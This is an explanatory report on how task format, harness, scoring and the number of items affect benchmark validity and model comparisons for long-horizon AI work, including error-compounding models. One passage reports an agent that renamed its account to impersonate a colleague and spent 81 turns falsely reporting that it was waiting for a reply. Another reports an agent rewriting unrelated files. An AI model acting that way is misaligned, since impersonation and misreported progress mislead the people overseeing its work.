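# Task format and the validity of measuring AI capabilities for long-horizon work

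## The basic terms: task format, long-horizon work and validity

In an evaluation of an AI model, somebody, such as the model's developer or a potential customer, gives the model tasks, scores the results and draws a conclusion about what the model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, which lets people compare models. Each task has a subject, such as chemistry or programming, and a format, which is everything else about the task, including its length, the form of the answer, the help the model gets and how the answer is scored. The format needs particular attention when the conclusion is about work that takes a person hours, days or weeks, because test tasks are usually shorter and tidier than that work.

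The same request can appear in very different formats. Tabulate, a Python library that prints data as text tables, once had a bug that misaligned the headers with the data when a user hid a named index column (the column of row labels). The fix is to change one condition in one function. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this bug in a benchmark of program repairs.

A test-writer could turn the repair task into a multiple-choice question by printing the function and offering four possible edits. A right answer could mean that the model can recognise a good repair when shown one, that it only ruled out the three bad edits, or that it guessed, which works one time in four.

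Without the options, the model has to diagnose the fault itself and state the cause in a sentence or two. It still does not have to find the function, because the test-writer has already done that.

Fang and colleagues present the fault as an agent task. The model gets the whole repository (the project's collection of code), a command line and some failing tests, and over many turns it reads and edits the code and reruns the tests. Success shows that the model can find and repair the fault, at least as far as the tests can detect.

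Now suppose that users keep complaining that tables come out wrong, and the library's maintainer asks the model to fix this before the next release, a project that takes a week. Nobody has written the failing tests. The model has to work out which complaints describe real faults, decide how the library should behave, and avoid breaking programs that rely on the old behaviour. It succeeds only if the maintainer is satisfied with the result. This format could reveal a kind of judgement that the other formats don't require, but it yields only one verdict for a week's work, and another maintainer might have judged it differently.

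The Remote Labor Index is fairly close to that last format. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, and human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the one a paid professional made. In the July 2026 results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's model Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, the highest rate up to then.

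The form of the answer can affect scores on its own. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question, where guessing gives 10%. When they removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models they tried, and the ranking of the models changed. Those models date from 2024 and 2025 and are weak by current standards, but the hints are in the options themselves, so they will still be there for newer models.

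### The parts of a format

The table lists the choices that make up a format, with one possible setting of each for the tabulate fault.

| Part | What the test-writer chooses | A setting for the tabulate fault |
|---|---|---|
| Length | How much work lies between the request and a finished result | One repair |
| Form of answer | Whether the model picks, writes or builds something | An edit to the source code |
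| Instructions | How exactly the request describes the goal | "Make these failing tests pass" |
| Feedback | What the model can learn about an attempt while it can still change it | Test results, as often as it likes |
| Context | The background material that comes with the request | The repository, without the maintainers' past discussions |
| Tools and harness | What the model can operate, and through what software | A command line, one command per turn |
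| Budget | The limit on time, turns, text or money | 100 turns or 30 minutes |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, and who or what decides | All the target tests pass |

The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) include in it the loop that keeps calling the model, the sandbox where its commands run, the store for its notes, and the logic for retrying after a failure. They report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and separating their effects takes extra work. For this reason, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 coding tasks by experienced engineers, lists rerunning all its models under one shared harness as future work.

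Changes to the instructions affect some models more than others. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) compares several ways of writing a software specification. The choice barely mattered for two frontier models, Sonnet and GPT-5. But Gemini Flash, the weakest model in the comparison, built 33% of the requested API routes (the addresses at which a web service takes requests) from a prose description and 100% from a specification written as typed code. The gap between these models would therefore be much wider on a benchmark with prose instructions than on one with typed specifications.

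A cheaper model with feedback can far outperform a more expensive one without it. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), coding agents tried to repair rule violations in 25 proposed code changes. Working alone, Sonnet succeeded in 46% of runs and the more expensive Fable in 45%. With a list of findings from an outside check, Sonnet reached 90% and Fable 93%. The scoring rule also affected the results. Fable's runs with feedback scored 100% when the scorer only inspected the code, and 93% when the project also had to build.

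An equal budget is hard to define, because the same amount of money buys less work from a more expensive model. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety allows up to 24 hours per project and normally $50. It raised the spending limit to $150 for Fable 5, because that model costs more per unit of text and would otherwise have reached the $50 limit on many projects.

### What makes a task long

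A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps and does not split into independent short pieces. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) describe this dependence as later activities relying on earlier outputs and on changes to a shared state, such as a set of files or a database.

A large amount of work counts as one long task only if its parts depend on one another. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A thousand people could finish them in an hour, and a mistake in one problem would not affect the others. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where adding people helps much less because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The same reasoning applies to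 the Remote Labor Index, which represents over 6,000 hours of professional work across 240 separate projects. The average of about 25 hours per project is a better guide to the length of its tasks than the total.

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse agents do when they have to build on their own earlier work. They collected 100 chains of real bugs, about three to a chain, in which the fixes touch overlapping code. Across seven models, agents solved an average of 58.9% of bugs when the developers' own fixes for the earlier bugs were already in place, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes. In one chain, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug it was fixing. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model could solve most of the bugs from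 a correct start, which may have raised the 58.9% somewhat. Still, all 21 combinations of model and set-up did worse when the agent inherited its own work.

Problems presented together can also depend on each other. The tabulate fault is in the same function as a second fault, which gives an empty table headers it should not have. Fang and colleagues combine such faults into single tasks without telling the model how many there are. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol repaired every fault presented alone, but solved 78.6% of the tasks that combined three.

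Researchers do not fully agree on how to measure a task's length. Chen and colleagues count the sequential decisions it requires. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, doubt that any single count is enough, and call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on retaining state, keeping track of dependencies or recovering from errors over repeated interactions. METR uses the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. From these times it derives a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing it.

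All of these describe the task, not the length of a particular run. As *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out, an agent that spends 50 actions failing at a simple job is failing at a short task. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The log is long, but the agent had made only two changes to its environment, both of them mistakes.

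Two other properties often get mixed up with a long horizon. Long context belongs to the model: it is the amount of text the model can attend to at once. Long-term memory belongs to the whole system, and means that information from one step or session remains available in a later one. Chen and colleagues argue that each can occur without the others:

- A harness that keeps summarising earlier work can carry a long task through a short context, at some risk of losing a detail that matters.
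- A model with an enormous context has no long-term memory if every session starts blank.
- An assistant that remembers a user's preferences between brief, unrelated chats has long-term memory and never meets a long task.

Searching ten million words for a few facts may require a lot of context, but METR does not count it as long work because many readers could divide up the text. *ChainSWE* also offers some evidence on memory. Jin and colleagues ran the chains a third time and let each agent keep its full conversation from one bug to the next. The success rate was 36.9%, almost the same as the 36.5% without it. Remembering the earlier work evidently did not undo the damage it had done to the code, though a better-organised memory than a transcript might have helped more.

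### Construct, reliability and validity

The vocabulary for judging a test comes from educational and psychological measurement. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure. For the tabulate tasks, the construct might be "can repair a known fault" or, much more ambitiously, "can maintain a software library". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) describes two ways a test can miss its construct. The test may leave out part of the construct, as the agent run leaves out the decision about which complaints matter. Or its scores may depend on something outside the construct, such as hints in multiple-choice options.

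Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result. Classical test theory treats an observed score $X$ as a true score $T$ plus random error $E$, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences:

$$X = T + E, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

If luck accounts for half of the variation in scores among models, the test's reliability $\rho$ is 0.5. Lengthening the test to $k$ times as many tasks of the same kind changes its reliability to $k\rho / (1 + (k-1)\rho)$, so four times as many tasks would raise it from 0.5 to 0.8. Adding that many tasks takes little work with multiple-choice questions and a great deal with week-long projects, which is one reason short formats persist.

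A reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. Chandak and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests reliably measure how well a model answers multiple-choice questions but are a poor measure of its ability to produce an answer. On a set of hard maths problems, they compared whether a model was marked correct in the multiple-choice version with whether its freely written answers passed a strict check. Agreement between the two was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

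Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from the American Educational Research Association (AERA), therefore treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake. The distinction matters when one score has to serve two purposes, because it can be valid for one and not the other.

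The Remote Labor Index is a good example. Human evaluation is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the machine's version. The Center tuned the judge until it matched the human verdicts on four older models, then tried it on newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the full set of models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The judge's scores are therefore reasonable evidence of which models are improving, but they would overstate the share of freelance projects a model could take over by a factor of two or three. The ranking also needs some care when models score close together. On 240 projects, the judge's gap between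 GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 amounts to two projects, while the human evaluators found a gap of five.

Some theorists don't tie validity to use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a rival account in which validity is a feature of the instrument. On this account, an instrument is valid if, for instance, the attribute causes its readings, roughly as heat moves a thermometer. The paper favors attaching validity to the interpretation and its supporting argument. This seems more practical for AI benchmarks, since the same published scores are used in very different decisions.

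Forecasters extrapolate trends in capability measurements, and companies use them to choose products. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025), a paper from the software vendor Kamiwaza, argues that standard benchmarks lead businesses to choose the wrong models for routine office tasks. METR prioritises evaluations that help people assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own. Which errors do the most harm depends on how the score is used. A buyer suffers when a score overstates what a model can do, and so should want a test with the tools and budget that the firm will really use. A safety assessor has more to fear from a score that understates it, perhaps because the harness was poor or the budget ran out, and so should want the strongest set-up that anyone could plausibly put together.

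## When a test can tell two models apart

On the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators put Opus 4.8 five projects ahead of GPT-5.5. Whether a gap like that reflects a real difference depends on the number of tasks and on how hard they are for those two models. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, accounts for difficulty. It uses a record of which test-takers passed which questions, or items, to estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together.

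### Ability, difficulty and information

The simplest item response model, often called the Rasch model, gives each AI model an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$. If $P$ is the probability of success, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of $P$ divided by the probability of failure) equal ability minus difficulty:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, two units to 88% and three to 95%, so equal gains in ability raise the score by less and less. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies this statistical model to AI benchmarks, along with a two-parameter version that also gives each item a discrimination $a$, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

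An item's Fisher information measures how precisely its result pins down a model's ability. In the two-parameter version it is

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that the factor $P(1-P)$ is the uncertainty about the result, which is largest when a pass and a failure are equally likely. If a model nearly always passes an item, another pass adds little information. With $a = 1$, an item's information is 0.25 if the model passes it half the time and 0.0196 if it passes 98% of the time, so about thirteen of the easier items provide as much information as one item at 50%. Items that a model nearly always fails also provide little information.

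Many items in current benchmarks do little to tell models apart. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) starts from a suite of 5,255 items and notes that when an item is too easy or too hard to separate the models, its difficulty estimate diverges to infinity. In *DualEval* (2026), the most informative 10% of items ranked the models much as the full set did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 in each of three domains.

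Keeping only those items would save a lot of money, but the selection is reliable only for the models used to make it. An item that every model fails today can't help rank them, but it may be among the most useful in a year, so *DualEval* recommends recalibrating as models improve. The selection is also least reliable for the strongest models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the estimated information of many items collapses at both ends of the ability range. Part of that collapse comes from treating the estimated difficulties as exact, and averaging over their uncertainty largely avoids it.

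### How many items a comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items $n$ needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between the average scores of models A and B:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The $z$ terms depend on the error rates we accept. For a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of finding a real one (a "power" of 80%), the square of their sum is about 7.85. The $\sigma^2$ terms measure random variation in each model's answers, which averages out over $K$ attempts at each item. $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the models' true success rates varies from item to item.

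Take two models one log-odds unit apart, and suppose that all items are equally difficult and each model gets one attempt. Then $\omega^2$ is zero and each $\sigma^2$ is just $P(1-P)$. On items that the weaker model passes 50% of the time, the stronger passes 73.1%, and

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.250 + 0.197}{0.231^2} \approx 66$$

On items that the weaker model passes 98% of the time, the stronger passes 99.3%. The difference in ability is the same as before, but the gap in scores has shrunk to about 1.25 points, and the comparison needs 1,346 items per model.

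Real tests mix easy and hard items, so it helps to give both models the same items and compare their results on each one. This removes the noise that comes from some items being hard for everyone. In one of Miller's examples, it cuts the variance by a third, and detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes the standard way to make this comparison, McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the two models disagree.

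Repeated attempts also help, up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further attempts would help little, because only more questions can reduce the noise from $\omega^2$.

Two complications push the requirement back up:

- Related items count for less than independent ones. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Coding tasks from a single repository probably have the same problem.
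- Comparing many models produces many chances for a false difference. Six models make fifteen pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their order held up only when the analysis accounted for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

Tests of long work tend to have few tasks and low success rates, which makes it hard to tell two models apart. By the formula for unpaired scores, it would take about 2,400 projects per model to confirm a true gap as large as the one between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index. With the 240 projects that exist, a rival would need to succeed on about 14%, more than twice GPT-5.5's rate, to have an 80% chance of showing its lead over GPT-5.5. Comparing the two models project by project might reduce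 the number of projects needed, but probably not by a factor of ten. However, long tasks can make models easier to distinguish because small differences in per-step accuracy compound over many steps, so models that nearly tie on short tasks can be far apart on long ones.

### Guessing and faulty items

Multiple choice lets models gain points by guessing. If a model knows the answer with probability $P$ and otherwise guesses at random among four options, its expected score is $0.25 + 0.75P$. Expected scores then range from 25% to 100% instead of from 0 to 100%, so every gap between models shrinks by a quarter, and the guesses also add noise. The table applies this to the same two models, which are one log-odds unit apart.

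| Weaker model knows | Stronger model knows | Items per model, open answers | Items per model, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 514 | 5,271 |
| 10% | 23% | 121 | 372 |
| 50% | 73% | 66 | 104 |
| 90% | 96% | 272 | 371 |
| 98% | 99.3% | 1,346 | 1,802 |

Guessing matters most on hard items, where it can multiply the sample size needed to tell two models apart by as much as ten. It matters less when scores are near the maximum, because a model that can answer nearly every item rarely has to guess.

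The real floor can be well above 25%. For *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote four-option questions about long recordings and removed those that a model could guess. GPT-5.4 still got 40.9% right from the questions and options alone. Chandak and colleagues' small model, which saw only the options, scored 39% on MMLU, the four-option predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The same method scored 87% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset that other researchers had selected to reduce this problem. A model that sees the question may not use such hints, so these figures show that the floor can be high but don't measure it for every model.

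Faulty items also cause trouble when scores are near 100%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of fifteen benchmarks that researchers had treated as saturated, and found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the example with the weaker model at 98%, suppose that 5% of the items have a wrong answer key and both models always fail them. The unpaired comparison then needs about 6,500 items instead of 1,346, but an item-by-item comparison needs only about 1,420 because the shared failures cancel out. This remedy fails if the wrong key matches a common mistake, because the weaker model may then get points for making it.

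Researchers tend to blame a model's last few errors on a faulty answer key and stop using the benchmark. After cleaning the benchmark data, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found kinds of questions that frontier models of the time consistently got wrong, which the noisy data had hidden.

Faults in a benchmark can create false differences between models as well as hide real ones. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to audit six benchmarks, then repaired or removed flawed questions and graded new answers with a better method. On PHYBench, the original scores ranged from 26.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol to 46.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The automatic grader compared the form of expressions, and gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ where the key had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. After the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini and Fable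 5 all scored between 87% and 91%, and the spread shrank from 20 points to less than 3.

After the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, grew from 15 points (32.3% against 17.7%) to 33 (87.5% against 54.6%), or from about 0.8 log-odds units to 1.8. The later figures cover 54 of the original 70 challenges, so some of the change may come from the selection. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the lead grew from 6 points to 14. This may overstate the true gap, because the physicists had reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt, and removing flawed questions from that group favours GPT-5.6-Sol.

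### When the form of the answer changes the level, and when it changes the order

If removing the options makes every item harder by the same amount, every model's log-odds of success fall equally and the models stay in the same order. The order can change only if the new format requires something that some models do better or worse than their overall ability predicts. Both simple item response models rule this out because they give the more able model a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* therefore adds a distance between each model and each item, with a shorter distance raising the chance of success.

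*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of a test's format changing models' scores but not their ranking. The researchers asked six chatbots questions about one day's BBC News stories, first with five answer options and then without, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without, depending on which of three AI graders marked the open answers. The six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats with all three graders.

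The weakest chatbot lost 22 points and the strongest ones lost 11 to 13. This difference doesn't by itself show that the format affects models differently, because an equal drop in log-odds produces unequal drops in points when models start from different scores. For example, a drop of one log-odds unit, about the average here, takes a model from 95% to 87% and another from 70% to 46%.

The order may have held because a chatbot has to find the right article in either format, and Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of the errors in their main study to the search for sources. But the result is based on a single day's questions, of which Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100. The top three chatbots were within two points of each other over the two weeks of the main study, so luck probably played some part in their order staying exactly the same.

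*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found a similar result with MMLU questions. Five models answered 50 questions in both formats, each under two set-ups, and scored 85.4% with options and 76.2% without. Every model lost between 7 and 11 points, so removing the options could only reorder models that had scored within four points of each other. Some of the drop came from questions that made little sense without their options. Leaving out three such questions reduced the gap from 8.8 points to 6.0 in the simpler set-up.

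In the same experiment, two models also clearly changed order between formats. On 70 items testing whether a model resists flattering the user, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open answers. In log-odds, GPT-5.2 gained about 0.1 from the change of format and Opus gained about 1.4, so a shift common to both models can't explain the results. Gringras suggests that it may matter whether the model sees the flattering option. A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open ones, so the judge may also have contributed to the reversal.

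Open answers don't always separate models better. On BBQ, a test of social bias, all five models scored 97.5% or above with open answers, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores narrowed from 6.7 points to 2.5.

Asking models the same questions in two formats makes it easier to see why their ranking changes. Huang and colleagues asked 1,080 questions about audio recordings from ten minutes to over two hours long, once as multiple choice and once with open answers. AI judges scored the open answers against a list of criteria. Among five closed models, Gemini 3 Flash came fourth in multiple choice with 66.3%, while the leader, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, scored 74.6%. In open answers, Gemini came first with 54.6%, ahead of Qwen's 50.8%. The other four models kept their order.

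Much of the difference came from questions about when something happened. One question asked when the first customer testimonial begins in a recording of about ten minutes. All five models picked 08:12 from four options, but none gave that time without the options. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model whose timing did not get worse as recordings grew longer, so a format that requires the model to produce a time favours it. In 19% of all answer pairs, only the multiple-choice answer was right, and in 6% only the open answer was. The 6% includes answers to a summary question that all five models answered correctly in their own words, but for which four chose a more dramatic wrong option in multiple choice.

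A format can also appear to separate models better simply because it moves their scores away from the ceiling. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models write English test items for schools, and an automated evaluator passed or failed each one. Pass rates for multiple-choice items ranged from 95.2% to 99.1% across four models, a spread of 3.9 points. For fill-in-the-blank items, they ranged from 82.8% to 96.7% across five models, a spread of 13.9 points.

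In log-odds, though, the two spreads are almost the same, at about 1.75 and 1.8. The practical advantage of fill-in items is that separating the best model from the worst takes only about 71 of them, compared with about 275 multiple-choice items. The study had thousands of items, so multiple choice still separated its top and bottom models easily. The comparison is rough because two of the fill-in models wrote no multiple-choice items and the multiple-choice figures pool several versions of the procedure.

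Chandak and colleagues found that models ranked differently on multiple-choice questions than on the same questions with the options removed, but some of those differences are probably noise. They tested 17 models on 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science set, using only questions that human annotators judged answerable without the options. Another model checked each free answer against the reference. Some open-weight models, such as a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, ranked lower on free answers, while small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Nano ranked higher. They suggest that training for chat helps with free answers. They mark some of the changes in rank as statistically significant, but the rest may be noise. With 126 questions, an unpaired comparison of two models scoring near 50% reliably detects only gaps of about 17 percentage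 points or more.

How well one format predicts the ranking in another also varies by subject. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compared the two formats on questions about images. On V\*Bench, the rank agreement was 0.67, so about 84% of pairs of models came out in the same order. On A-OKVQA, it was 0.09, or about 55% of pairs, which is close to chance. Agreement can be that low because the formats measure different things, or because the models perform too similarly for their order to be stable.

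Similar averages don't prove that two formats measure the same thing. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six clinical cases, each in multiple-choice and free-answer form. The models passed 8 of 42 attempts in multiple choice and 12 of 42 with free answers, a difference well within chance. But 16 of the 42 verdicts changed between formats, with ten passes only in free answers and six only in multiple choice. On a case about the cervical spine, one model passed when given options and all seven passed without them. Six cases are too few to show how common such changes are.

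## How small error rates add up over many steps

The simplest account of how errors compound over a long task supposes that the task has $n$ steps, that a model gets each step right with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before, and that it never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing the task is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

and the length it completes half the time is

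$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% per-step accuracy completes 37% of hundred-step tasks, and its success rate falls to half at about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it completes 90% of hundred-step tasks, and its success rate falls to half at about 693 steps.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
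| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

At high accuracies, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a point to a single-step score, and raising it to 99.75% adds another quarter of a point, but each change roughly doubles that length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that scores on short tests can make progress look slow while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

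### What a longer test adds

By the formula for unpaired scores, telling the 99% model from the 99.9% model takes about 1,056 single-step items per model, or about nine tasks of 100 steps each. Those nine tasks contain 900 steps, so the test is nearly as long. The small reduction in steps isn't real, because the formula is only approximate for so few tasks.

Scoring a long task as a single pass or fail loses information. Compared with recording the result of each of 100 separate steps, one all-or-nothing score keeps only 58% of the Fisher information about the per-step success rate $p$ for the 99% model, and 95% for the 99.9% model.

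If accuracy is the same at every step and mistakes are never repaired, a longer task gives little or no extra information per step. It does make small differences in per-step accuracy easier to see. These differences matter in practice, because a customer with a hundred-step job cares a great deal whether it comes back right one time in three or nine times in ten. But if these assumptions held exactly, nobody would need long tasks to measure ability, because results on enough single steps would predict results on long tasks. Long tasks can tell us something new only where the assumptions fail, for instance because accuracy changes along the way or because the AI repairs its mistakes.

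### Carrying out a plan that is already given

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the researchers gave the model a word, and the model looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the researchers chose the words and supplied their values, the model only had to execute the steps.

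Most of the open models tested got the first step right almost every time without writing out any reasoning. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If accuracy per turn were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result, but it actually fell as the runs went on.

Part of the fall in accuracy could come from the growing length of the conversation. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. Even for these models, accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This may happen because models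 are trained to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a string of mistakes another mistake is a likely continuation.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. With thinking enabled, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues found that the reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which may explain why the errors did no harm.

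They also gave reasoning models many words in a single turn and looked for the largest number of steps each model could complete at least 80% of the time. The last column below gives the constant per-step accuracy that would produce each of these step counts.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied per-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
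| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 managed five times as many steps as Claude 4 Sonnet, although their implied per-step accuracies differ by only 0.04 percentage points. Detecting that difference with single-step items would take about 28,000 items per model. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. The step counts also don't carry over directly to work in which each step depends on earlier ones, since a model can add up a list of numbers in any order or in several parts.

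### The same step can be harder in a longer task

Two newer experiments also found that accuracy changes over a long task, and they help explain why. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records and scored several parts of each step separately. The model had to number each record, add two integers and report whether it had seen the record's code before.

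The model made no numbering errors in the 8,000 steps of the 20 runs, but its errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It missed repeats from 150 or 300 steps back, which could only occur late in the run, and more often mistook new codes for old ones. It did not get worse at spotting repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier. A single per-step accuracy would not show these differences. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in every run.

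*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared identical steps inside shorter and longer tasks. Each task was a chain of small calculations, in which the model multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Three further experiments also found a drop. In one, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

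Both models reasoned before answering, so reasoning doesn't guarantee constant accuracy, even if it protects a model from its earlier mistakes. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists caused most of the drop, although they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). When Zhao started a new task at step 25 from the correct intermediate result, the error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. This suggests that splitting up long work can help if somebody can verify the result at the split.

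These experiments used small models and artificial tasks, but the scores of much stronger models also fall as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes that play out in stages. At 13 stages, Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness and GPT-6 Astra both scored roughly a fifth of their scores on short sequences, although GPT-6 Astra declined much less in OpenAI's Codex harness. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of operating a computer, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of workflows under 45 minutes, while no model completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes. Neither result shows that errors compound at a fixed rate, because the longer tasks may also contain harder steps.

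### The half-life account

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding errors to METR's tasks, whose length is the time a skilled person needs. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human time, if it hasn't failed yet, never changes. The argument runs as follows:

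1. A longer task contains more subtasks, in proportion to its human time.
2. The agent has to get every subtask right, and a single failure sinks the whole attempt.
3. The chance of failure per minute of human time is the same throughout the task and across tasks, and failures are independent.
4. Success therefore declines exponentially with task length, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample.

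If $T_{50}$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The 50% time horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent that must succeed 80% of the time can handle tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and one that must succeed 99% of the time, about one seventieth as long.

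Ord found that the half-life curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons as 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.25, while the half-life curve predicts 0.32. Ord considered this difference to be within the noise.

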